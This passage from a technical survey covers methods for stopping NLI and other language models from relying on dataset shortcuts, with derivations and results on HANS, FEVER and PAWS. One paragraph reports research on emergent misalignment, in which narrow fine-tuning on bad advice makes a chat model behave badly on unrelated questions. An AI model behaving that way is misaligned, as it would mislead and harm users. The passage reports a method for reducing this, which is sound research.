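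The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs. The last row gives results with the main model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, weighted by 0.3, added to the product's loss.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, standard | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 50.1 |
| BERT, standard | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
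| BERT, product of experts plus cross-entropy | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

Product of experts raises accuracy by 30 points on the non-entailed items and lowers it by 17 on the entailed ones. Part of the improvement comes from BERT predicting entailment less often in general, so the net gain is about six points. The resulting overall accuracy is still as good as the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues reported for product of experts with hand-made overlap features. Adding ordinary cross-entropy recovers most of the lost MNLI accuracy and keeps most of the net gain.

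Debiasing with the weak learner helped less with cues in the hypothesis. On the hard subset of MNLI, BERT scored 77.0% with standard training, 76.5% with product of experts, and 77.6% with product of experts plus cross-entropy. The standard deviations are about half a point, so these scores hardly differ, even though negation, one such cue, was as common as word overlap among TinyBERT's confident errors.

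Results on other tasks were mixed. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on FEVER-Symmetric but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on ordinary FEVER data. The product alone raised F1 by only one point on Adversarial SQuAD and lowered it by more than five on ordinary SQuAD. Adding cross-entropy increased the adversarial gain to three points and reduced the drop on ordinary SQuAD to two. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak learner picks up more useful information on SQuAD, so removing all of it hurts performance.

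They also trained on SNLI and tested on other inference datasets, whose cues may differ. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail and from 58.3% to 62.8% on SPR, but fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set from GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests.

### How weak the weak learner must be

Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with weak learners of up to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, the main model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS items rose, while its MNLI accuracy fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak learner, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed items right.

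That model had learned to almost never predict "entailment". It got 3% of the entailed items right, so its HANS average was 50%, the same as guessing. On MNLI it scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

In Xiong and colleagues' formula, the best main model is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/b$, where $b$ is the biased model's prediction. If $b$ is nearly as good as the best possible prediction, the ratio is about the same for every label and the main model has nothing left to learn. If $b$ is also overconfident, the ratio is highest for labels that are probably wrong. A larger weak learner also makes fewer mistakes on the training set, which leaves fewer examples with a large gradient.

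The right size for the weak learner therefore depends on the task, and choosing it by accuracy on counterexamples alone is misleading. A researcher who looked only at non-entailed HANS items would have picked the 41-million-parameter model.

### When nearly every example carries the cue

Even a suitable weak learner needs some counterexamples in the training data to get wrong. To find out how many, Sanh and colleagues added a digit to the start of each hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI training examples. The digit represented the correct label with probability $p_{cheat}$ and one of the two wrong labels otherwise. They trained TinyBERT and BERT on these examples and tested them on data where the digit gave no information about the label.

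TinyBERT's test accuracy fell as the digit became more reliable and reached 0% at $p_{cheat} = 0.9$. Sanh and colleagues describe the test digits as random, but a model that followed random digits would be right a third of the time. The 0% accuracy suggests that the test digits always stood for a wrong label.

From $p_{cheat} = 0.6$ upwards, BERT's accuracy fell faster with standard training than with product of experts. But product of experts also failed when the digit was almost always right. The digit is wrong in 2,000 of the 20,000 examples at $p_{cheat} = 0.9$, and in only 200 at 0.99. The main model then has to learn the whole task from a few hundred examples, because the weak learner already predicts the rest correctly. Sanh and colleagues call this a "few-shot regime".

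### The same architecture on 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues limit the training data instead. Their biased model, which they call a *shallow model*, is another BERT-base. They train it for three epochs on 2,000 random examples out of 392,000 for MNLI, and for four epochs on 500 examples for QQP.

A random sample of 2,000 MNLI examples contains few counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts, it would include about eleven examples that support the rule and one that contradicts it. Standard training on the full set eventually fits the counterexamples, but the few in the sample do little to reduce the shallow model's reliance on the rule.

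Utama and colleagues choose the sample size and the number of epochs by checking two conditions on the training examples left out of the sample. Accuracy should be around 60% to 70%, and more than 90% of the predictions should have a confidence above 0.9. Neither condition requires a challenge set, so they make the choice without using HANS.

Because the sample is random, the shallow model could differ from run to run. Utama and colleagues trained ten on MNLI. One failed and guessed at random, which is easy to spot, and the other nine had accuracies between 61% and 65%. They split the MNLI development set by whether a simple word-overlap classifier got each item right. The shallow models scored 79–85% on the items it got right and 56–59% on the rest. When the split was based on a hypothesis-only classifier instead, they scored 72–77% and 48–50%. The gaps show that the shallow models relied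 on both cues. But a model that only copied one of the classifiers would have got every item that classifier missed wrong, so the shallow models had also learned other cues or part of the task.

#### Annealing

A biased model that has picked up several cues discounts more of the training data than one built for a single cue, and the main model loses ordinary accuracy. To limit this, Utama and colleagues make the biased model's probabilities less extreme as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace $b$ with

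$$b_j^{(t)} = \frac{b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_{k} b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}.$$

The exponent $\alpha_t$ decreases linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum $a$. With $a = 0.8$, the value they used throughout, a prediction of $(0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$ becomes about $(0.83, 0.08, 0.08)$. With $a = 0$, it would become uniform, and training would end with ordinary cross-entropy. Learned-mixin uses the same operation with $g(x)$ as the exponent, but here a fixed schedule sets the exponent, which is the same for every example.

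Annealing also partly corrects the overconfidence of a model that is more than 90% confident in most of its predictions but right on only 60% to 70% of examples.

The minimum $a$ can't be too low. Utama and colleagues varied it on QQP, using the shallow model to reweight examples instead of in a product of experts. Annealing gave a reasonable compromise between ordinary and PAWS scores with minimums down to about 0.6, but at 0 the model performed like one trained normally. Exposure to the cue near the end of training was enough for the model to relearn it.

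#### Known cues and automatic ones compared

The next table compares results for product of experts when the biased model is built for a named cue and when it is the shallow model. The named cue is word overlap for MNLI and QQP, and features of the claim for FEVER. Scores are accuracy, except that QQP and PAWS have separate F1 scores for duplicate and non-duplicate questions.

| Test set | Standard training | Known cue | Shallow model | Shallow model, annealed |
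|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| HANS | 61.5 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| QQP, duplicates | 87.9 | 84.3 | 77.4 | 80.7 |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.9 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 48.7 | 50.3 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.6 | 61.2 | 69.4 | 59.8 |

The shallow model does about as well as the known cue on HANS but loses two more points on MNLI. Annealing recovers about half of that difference but reduces the gain on HANS. On PAWS, the shallow model improves the score for non-duplicates the most, but the score for duplicates falls, and the score on ordinary QQP falls by more than ten points. As on HANS, part of the improvement comes from the model predicting less often that two sentences match.

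The comparison on FEVER is rough because Utama and colleagues took the known-cue scores for MNLI and FEVER from earlier papers. The 66.2 comes from an experiment by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, in which the known-cue method gained almost ten points, not the three that the table implies.

The shallow model also worked with two other training methods, reweighting and confidence regularisation. With both methods, its results were within one and a half points of those obtained with the known cue on HANS, and within one point on FEVER-Symmetric. With confidence regularisation, MNLI accuracy dropped only from 84.5% to 83.9%.

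Not naming the cue may keep the model from becoming robust to one cue at the expense of others. Utama and colleagues tested MNLI models on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation against the overlap cue raised scores on two of them by just over a point and slightly lowered scores on the other two. With the shallow model, scores rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average. Most of these differences are small, but the direction is consistent.

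### Low and high capacity trained together

*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* trains a smaller and a larger model at the same time, so that the larger one can learn the harder patterns while the smaller one is still training. If the smaller model is trained alone and then frozen, it learns too much of the task. For MNLI, the larger model is BERT, and the smaller is an attention model that compares the words of the two sentences and doesn't have BERT's pretraining.

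Write $h$ and $l$ for the contributions of the high- and low-capacity models, and $P(y)$ for how common each label is. The loss on an example is

$$-\log \hat y^{\,e}_y \;-\; w \log \hat y^{\,l}_y, \qquad \hat y^{\,e} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log h + \log l + \log P(y)), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log l + \log P(y)).$$

The first term trains the ensemble. The second, with $w = 0.2$, trains the smaller model to predict the label by itself. If both models could represent a cue, the total loss is lower when the smaller one does. Only the larger model can represent complex patterns well, so it should learn those.

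Even with these terms, both models can still learn the same cue, each with part of the confidence. Clark and colleagues therefore require each model to predict through a small classifier that fits the batch's labels as well as possible. For every batch, each network turns the examples into short feature vectors, and a solver fits a separate classifier to each network's vectors. The ensemble multiplies the two classifiers' predictions, and the gradient flows back through the fitting step into both networks.

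With this constraint, sharing a cue raises the loss. Suppose a cue indicates contradiction with 90% reliability and both networks encode it. Fitted separately, each classifier gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. Their product gives contradiction 0.994, which is far too confident, and the average loss is 0.58. If only one network encodes the cue, the product is correctly calibrated and the average loss is 0.39. Training can therefore lower the loss by removing the cue from one network. In terms of the earlier derivation from Bayes' rule, this pushes the two sets of features towards conditional independence given the label.

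On MNLI, the constraint made little difference. The full method raised accuracy on the hard subset from 75.6% to 77.6% and on HANS from 61.0% to 64.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point. Without the constraint, the scores were 77.2% and 64.3%. On VQA-CP, the constraint raised accuracy from 59.1% to 68.4%, but choosing a better $w$ for the version without it removed most of that difference. Models can also score well on VQA-CP by inverting the common answers. On animal photographs with misleading backgrounds, the constraint slightly lowered accuracy.

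The division of labour depends on the two models having different capacities. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both, the results were often worse than without debiasing, and the model meant to be simpler often did as well as the main one on ordinary data.

Some simple patterns are legitimate. The words "how many" show that the answer should be a number, but the ensemble may leave that knowledge in the smaller model, which is discarded before testing. For VQA-CP, they therefore used the smaller model to rule out answers to which it assigned extremely low probability, with a threshold that removes the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time. This raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%.

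Clark and colleagues chose $w$ using development data from the out-of-distribution sets, which they acknowledge is not ideal. To limit the problem, they used the same value for every task and did not tune on HANS.

### The main model's own lower layers

The lower layers of BERT may be able to replace a separate biased model, because they mostly encode vocabulary and syntax, where many cues are found. However, Clark and colleagues tried layers 3 and 6 as their low-capacity model and got no improvement, perhaps because even those layers can represent a great deal.

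*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) uses layer 3 successfully with a different training scheme. It adds a small classifier with 0.5 million parameters to that layer. The classifier computes an attention weight $a_i$ for each token (a word or part of a word), takes the weighted average of the token vectors, and predicts the label from it. The classifier's loss updates only its own parameters, not BERT's.

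The classifier affects BERT in two ways. First, the tokens with the most attention are probably the ones that carry a cue, so the method adds random noise to each token's vector in proportion to $a_i$ before passing it to the higher layers. Second, each model sets the weight of the other's training examples. With $p_b$ and $p_m$ for the probabilities that the biased and main models give to the correct label, the weights are

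$$w_m = \begin{cases} 1-p_b & \text{if } p_b > 0.8\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad w_b = \begin{cases} p_m & \text{if } p_m < 0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An example that the biased model classifies correctly with 95% confidence gets a weight of only 0.05 in the main model's loss. The biased model's loss gives little weight to examples that are still hard for the main model, so early in training the biased model learns mostly from easy examples. The noise and the extra classifier are not used at test time.

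| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| No noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| No weights on the main model's examples | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| No weights on the biased model's examples | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

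Most of the gain comes from weighting the main model's examples, but weighting the biased model's examples matters almost as much. Without those weights, the biased model learns too much, as an oversized weak learner does. Its training accuracy on FEVER rises from 71% to 86%, and useful examples then count for less in the main model's training. One MNLI pair contrasts a man in "tip-top condition" with a man whose knees were bothering him. The contradiction has no obvious cue, but the unweighted biased model gave the correct label a probability of 77%. With the weights, the probability fell to 0%, so the main model could still learn from the pair. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned the layer and the two thresholds on the challenge sets, though they used one combination for all three tasks.

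Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the layers more directly in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, attaching a classifier to every layer of a BERT model trained on QQP. The classifiers on layers 1 to 5 did only slightly worse than those on higher layers when word overlap between the questions pointed to the right answer, but much worse when it pointed to the wrong one. The lower layers therefore contain the word-overlap cue but less of the information needed to override it.

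During training, Wang and colleagues add the layer-4 sentence vector to the top-layer vector before the final classifier. Layer 4 already supplies the shortcut cue, so the top layer has less need to encode it. At test time they use the top-layer vector alone. HANS accuracy rose from 62.3% to 72.6% and PAWS accuracy from 33.5% to 59.8%, while scores fell by 1.7 points on MNLI and 2.6 on QQP. With RoBERTa, HANS accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%.

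When they instead used the layer-4 classifier as the biased model in an ordinary product of experts, HANS accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. PAWS accuracy reached 59.2%, but accuracy on ordinary QQP fell from 91.0% to 79.7%. The same layer can therefore give very different results depending on how it is used in training, which may be why Clark and colleagues had no success with it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another method that looks for the unwanted feature inside the model. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, makes a chat model behave badly on unrelated questions. The paper treats this as a form of shortcut learning. Its method identifies an internal factor that correlates with the task, without labels for that factor, and modifies the gradients so that fine-tuning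 does not build new reliance on it. In a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method reduced misalignment about fivefold and preserved task performance. According to the paper's theory, identification becomes more accurate as the spurious correlation gets stronger.

### A separate biased model for each label

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, refine the weak learner by changing its training objective. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so evidence against two labels becomes evidence for the third. A hypothesis with no negation and little overlap with the premise has no cue for contradiction or entailment, so a weak learner may confidently label it neutral by elimination. Product of experts then down-weights the example as if it contained a cue for neutral.

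Jeon and colleagues train one binary classifier for each label, for example to separate contradiction from everything else. They call these classifiers *bias experts*. On MNLI and FEVER, a model with this binary objective was quicker than one with the usual three-way objective to become confident on examples that fit the cues, and slower to learn the counterexamples.

Training has three stages. First, an ordinary TinyBERT learns the full task and supplies $q$, its probability for the correct label of each example. Each bias expert, also a TinyBERT, then trains on weighted examples, with weight $q^\alpha$ for those with the expert's own label and $(1-q)^\alpha$ for all others. For MNLI, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so for the contradiction expert, an easy contradiction ($q = 0.9$) has weight 0.98, while one that the first model gets badly wrong ($q = 0.01$) has weight 0.40. The expert therefore learns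 mostly from typical cases of its own label. Finally, BERT trains in a product of experts where $b$ is a softmax over the bias experts' outputs, with ordinary cross-entropy added to the loss as in Sanh and colleagues' version.

HANS accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 67.9% for a version with three ordinary weak learners, and MNLI accuracy was almost the same (82.7% and 83.1%). HANS accuracy was 70.0% with only the binary classifiers and 68.5% with only the example weights. Most of the improvement over Sanh and colleagues' weak learner came from non-entailed lexical overlap items, where accuracy rose from 66% to 84%. On subsequence items it rose from 18% to 26%, so BERT still got most of those wrong.

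On PAWS, the method scored 58.1%, barely above the best earlier result. QQP has only two labels, so splitting the task into binary ones changes nothing, and only the example weights can help. The best $\alpha$ ranges from 0.01 on FEVER to 0.3 on QQP, and Jeon and colleagues leave open how to choose it without information about the cue.

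## Reweighting examples, softening targets and inferring groups

Besides combining a biased model with the main model in a product of experts, researchers can use it to set the weight of each training example, or how confident the main model should become on it. Some other methods use only the examples that a first model gets wrong, and others search a network's internal representations for counterexamples, which papers also call *minority examples*.

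### Example reweighting and debiased focal loss

*Example reweighting* multiplies the standard loss by one minus the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label $y$:

$$-(1-b_y)\,\log p_y.$$

In the earlier example of a hypothesis with "not", the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If contradiction is correct, the example is easy and gets a weight of 0.10. If entailment is correct, the example is a counterexample and gets a weight of 0.95.

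*Debiased focal loss*, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, adds an exponent:

$$-(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives standard training, and $\gamma=1$ gives example reweighting. The default, $\gamma=2$, reduces the easy example's weight to 0.01 but the counterexample's only to 0.90.

Neither loss generally removes a cue exactly. Suppose 90% of hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, the other two labels share the rest equally, and no other feature helps predict the label. Product of experts then trains the main model to give each label a probability of one third. With reweighting, the contradictions have a total weight of $0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.09$ and each other label has $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, so the best main model still gives contradiction a probability of 49%. With $\gamma=2$, that probability falls to 9%, so the model learns to treat "not" as evidence against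 contradiction. Reweighting cancels the cue exactly only when there are two labels and the biased model's probabilities are accurate.

Reweighting still does well on HANS. As a baseline in Clark and colleagues' experiments, it scored 69.2%, more than their product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model scored 69.3% using debiased focal loss with $\gamma=2$, three points more than with product of experts, and lost about half a point on MNLI. With $\gamma=3$ it reached 72.0%, but they chose that value on HANS, and MNLI accuracy fell to 82.8%. On FEVER-Symmetric, debiased focal loss scored 64.0%, about two points less than product of experts.

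A weaker main model loses more overall accuracy when debiasing removes training signal. With InferSent, an older sentence encoder, debiased focal loss raised accuracy on the hard subset of SNLI from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered it on the full test set from 84.2% to 73.5%.

### Confidence regularisation

Under reweighting, the main model can still become fully confident on an easy example, only more slowly. *Confidence regularisation*, which *Mind the Trade-off* introduced, limits that confidence. It first trains a teacher, a model with the same architecture as the main model, in the standard way. It then flattens the teacher's probabilities $t$ according to how easily the biased model gets the example right:

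$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_y}}.$$

The main model learns to reproduce these softened targets, with the loss $-\sum_j s_j \log p_j$.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.03 and 0.02. On the easy example, the exponent is 0.10, and the targets become 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. On the counterexample, the exponent is 0.95, and the targets stay close to the teacher's, at 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02.

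The next table compares how strongly one training step pushes up the correct label's logit under each loss. In the "early" columns, the main model gives contradiction a probability of 0.40, entailment 0.35 and neutral 0.25. In the "late" columns, it gives the correct label 0.90 and the others 0.05 each.

| Loss | Easy, early | Easy, late | Counterexample, early | Counterexample, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
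| Standard | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Example reweighting | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Product of experts | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Of these methods, only confidence regularisation lowers the main model's probability for the correct label, which it does when the model has become too confident on an easy example. Product of experts is the only one that keeps making large updates on counterexamples the main model already gets right.

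The softened target still ranks contradiction first, so the main model can learn to answer easy examples correctly. This probably explains why confidence regularisation reduces ordinary accuracy so little. In *Mind the Trade-off*, BERT's accuracy stayed at 84.3% on MNLI and rose from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points. Some of the HANS gain does not depend on the biased model, because training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities already raised accuracy to 64.4%.

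The same property limits how much of a cue the method removes. If "not" is again the only information and the teacher gives contradiction 90%, the softened targets average 45% for contradiction, so the main model would still choose it. Utama and colleagues used their shallow model with both methods and tested the results on PAWS. Reweighting raised the F1 score for non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.9, while confidence regularisation raised it only to 33.1. On QQP's own non-duplicates, F1 fell from 92.9 to 86.7 with reweighting and to 90.6 with confidence regularisation.

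As with product of experts, Mendelson and Belinkov found that these two losses make word overlap easier to extract from BERT's internal vectors.

### Learning from a first model's errors

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains a biased model and a main model side by side. Networks fit easy examples first, and to keep the biased model on those examples, the method replaces its cross-entropy loss with *generalised cross-entropy*, $(1-b_y^{\,q})/q$, where $b_y$ is the probability the biased model assigns to the example's label. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $b_y^{\,q}$. With $q=0.7$, an example whose label gets a probability of 0.90 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one whose label gets 0.05 keeps 12%, so training reinforces the biased model's early preferences.

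The main model uses ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

$$W = \frac{-\log b_y}{-\log b_y - \log p_y},$$

which compares the two models' losses on the same example. In the early state of the table, the easy example gets a weight of 0.10 and the counterexample 0.74. The weights change as training goes on. Once the main model also gives the easy example 0.90, its weight is back up to 0.5.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. When 99.5% of the digits had a colour that matched the digit, the method raised accuracy on test images without this correlation from 35% to 63%. They also showed that a correlation can be harmless. Networks trained to name the colour in similar data were right almost 100% of the time, because colour is easier to learn than shape.

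Liu and colleagues compared Learning from Failure with a simpler procedure, Just Train Twice, on two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and found the simpler one better. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model in the standard way for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, the *error set*.
3. Build a new training set in which each of these examples appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
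4. Train a second model on this set in the standard way.

Only whether the first model classified an example correctly matters, so an example it got right with 51% confidence counts the same as one it got right with 99%. The first model's training also has to stop early, because if the model fits the whole training set, the error set is empty and the second round is just standard training.

The choice of $\lambda$, which Liu and colleagues made using group labels, also needs care. Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples with a cue agree with it, and the first model gets exactly the other 100 wrong. With $\lambda=9$, those 100 counterexamples carry the same total weight as the other 900. With $\lambda=20$, they count as 2,000 examples against 900, and the second model learns the reverse association.

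*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares Just Train Twice with standard training on text datasets. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6% on MultiNLI and from 92.6% to 91.1% on CivilComments.

Choosing the error set only once seems to matter. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing examples again at every step, training only on the fraction with the highest current loss. This did substantially worse on the worst groups.

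*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) selects examples by how a model's predictions change during training, rather than by a single set of errors. A model *forgets* an example when it gets it right at one point in training and wrong later. The method treats such examples as minority examples and fine-tunes an already trained model on them alone. This improved BERT and XLNet, another pretrained model, on three challenge sets. The larger versions were more robust to begin with and still improved.

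Like product of experts, all of these methods can mistake wrongly labelled examples for counterexamples and give them too much influence.

### Inferring groups from representations

A trained network turns each input into a vector, and the vectors of examples with the same cue may be close together. Researchers can cluster the vectors and balance those groups as if they came from bias labels. Early results were modest. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, a 2020 clustering method called GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 72.6% to 76.2%.

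Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, replace general clustering with a simple test. They train a model in the standard way and compute the average vector, or centroid, of each class. They assign an example to the minority group if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own class's.

Their theory shows when this works. Let the label be $y=\pm1$ and give each example an intended feature equal to $y$ and a cue equal to $Ba$, where $a=\pm1$ agrees with $y$ with probability $\rho$. The centroid of class $y$ is then $((2\rho-1)By,\; y)$. A counterexample, with $a=-y$, lies closer to the other class exactly when

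$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

The method finds a minority group only if the cue is sufficiently larger than the intended feature in the network's representation. A cue that is right 90% of the time has to be 1.12 times as large, and one that is right 60% of the time has to be 2.24 times as large. Below that threshold, every counterexample stays on its own side. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases.

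Once the method has the two groups, it averages their means with equal weight, so the cue cancels out in the resulting class centre. It then learns to rescale and shift each coordinate so that examples move towards this centre. This shrinks the coordinates that carry the cue and keeps those that carry the intended feature. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of majority and minority examples. The rest of BERT stays frozen, so the whole procedure takes about 16 seconds on MultiNLI.

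Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 and 5.2 points. Group DRO, which needs bias labels for the whole training set, reached 77.7% and 69.9% on the worst groups. It's odd that a method without bias labels would beat Group DRO by almost ten points on CivilComments, and the scores on that dataset may not be comparable. For example, the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting, which also retrains the last layer, is 70.1% in Li, Liu and colleagues' table and 81.8% in Zheng and colleagues'. The evaluations may have grouped the comments differently.

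### InterpoLated Learning

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a first model's errors to change the representations of the other examples. They train TinyBERT in the standard way and call the training examples it gets wrong the minority and those it gets right the majority. Whenever the main model then processes a majority example $x_i$, the method picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mixes their vectors:

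$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\, f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5).$$

The classifier predicts the label from $z_i$, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Minority examples keep their own vectors, and there is no mixing at test time.

The earlier two-feature example shows why this can work. Within one class, the cue is $+1$ on majority examples and $-1$ on counterexamples, and the intended feature is the same on both. Mixing a majority example with a counterexample doesn't change the intended feature, but it changes the cue to $1-2\lambda$, which averages 0.5 and never turns negative. This weakens the cue on every majority example, while every example still contributes to the loss.

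The table gives accuracy with BERT-base, averaged over five runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 61.9 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 87.1 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 52.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 62.3 | 89.3 | 52.5 |
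| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 87.5 | 64.1 | 89.5 | 52.9 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 |

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, while average accuracy fell by half a point. The gains also held for larger models and other architectures. With T5-3B, a text-generating model with three billion parameters, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS.

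Part of the improvement comes from mixing itself. Mixup, an older technique that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, raised HANS accuracy to 69.3%, achieving about half of the total gain. On CivilComments, it accounted for about a third of the gain.

The choice of first model hardly matters, which is surprising because product of experts was sensitive to the size of the weak learner. HANS accuracy was 74.8% with BERT-large in place of TinyBERT, and 75.3% with the main model's own errors after two epochs. Korakakis and colleagues report that TinyBERT's errors include 95% of MNLI's true minority examples. They don't report what share of the errors are minority examples, but it is probably low, because TinyBERT got about a third of MNLI's development set wrong in Sanh and colleagues' experiments and only a few hundred training pairs contradict the word-overlap rule. Many of the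 examples that the method treats as minority examples may simply be hard.

Word overlap was about as easy to extract from the model after InterpoLated Learning as after standard training, so the method at least avoids the increase that Mendelson and Belinkov found with other losses. When 5% of the labels were wrong, InterpoLated Learning scored 64.8% on MNLI and standard training 41.8%. This result is harder to interpret, because so few wrong labels would normally lower standard training's score by far less than the 43 points it lost.

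### Divergence-based regularisation

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) masks influential tokens within an example. It first fine-tunes BERT in the standard way, then finds the three most influential tokens using integrated gradients, which estimate how much each token contributes to a prediction. A small network then predicts the label from these three tokens alone. The method treats higher variance in the network's probabilities across the labels as stronger evidence of a shortcut. It rescales this variance to between 0 and 1 within each batch and uses the result as the probability of masking the three tokens.

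The main model sees both versions of the example and learns from the loss

$$-\log p_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p, \tilde p), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p,\tilde p)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,m),$$

where $p$ is its prediction for the original, $\tilde p$ its prediction for the masked version, and $m$ the average of the two. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If masking "not" changes the prediction from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the second part is 0.15 before multiplying by $\lambda$, which is 1.5 for MNLI. The main model can lower it by depending less on "not".

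Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't use whether the small network's prediction is correct. A prediction of 0.90 for contradiction has the same variance whether the correct label is contradiction or entailment, so easy examples and counterexamples are equally likely to have their words removed. The score therefore separates examples with a strong cue from those without one.

The new method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on MNLI, and on MNLI's hard subset from 77.0% to 78.8%. Accuracy also rose from 55.1% to 59.2% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS. Li, Tang and colleagues write that the method beats all the others on HANS, but in their table, example reweighting ties with it and another baseline is 0.1 points ahead. Reweighting also did better on PAWS, at 57.4%, though its accuracy on ordinary QQP dropped to 85.2%, compared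 with 90.7% for the new method.

It's also unclear how well the three tokens represent cues. The small network got 97% of held-out MNLI training examples right, while classifiers that see a whole hypothesis get only about 55%. Its inputs are BERT's encodings of the tokens, and Li, Tang and colleagues choose the tokens by their contribution to the correct label, so either the encoding or the selection may reveal that label. Masking these tokens can then remove legitimate information along with cues. Masking them in every example, regardless of score, lowered HANS accuracy to 67.4% and MNLI accuracy to 83.9%.

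### When too few examples contradict the cue

Reweighting can only give more weight to counterexamples that are already in the training data. If the biased model is always right with full confidence, the main model learns nothing, as with product of experts. In that case, Just Train Twice has no misclassified examples to repeat, and InterpoLated Learning has no minority vectors to mix in.

The problem begins well before that point. Take $n$ examples with two labels, a cue that is right on a fraction $q$ of them, and an accurate biased model. The weights are $1-q$ where the cue is right and $q$ where it is wrong. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample then gives

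$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = 4\,n\,q(1-q).$$

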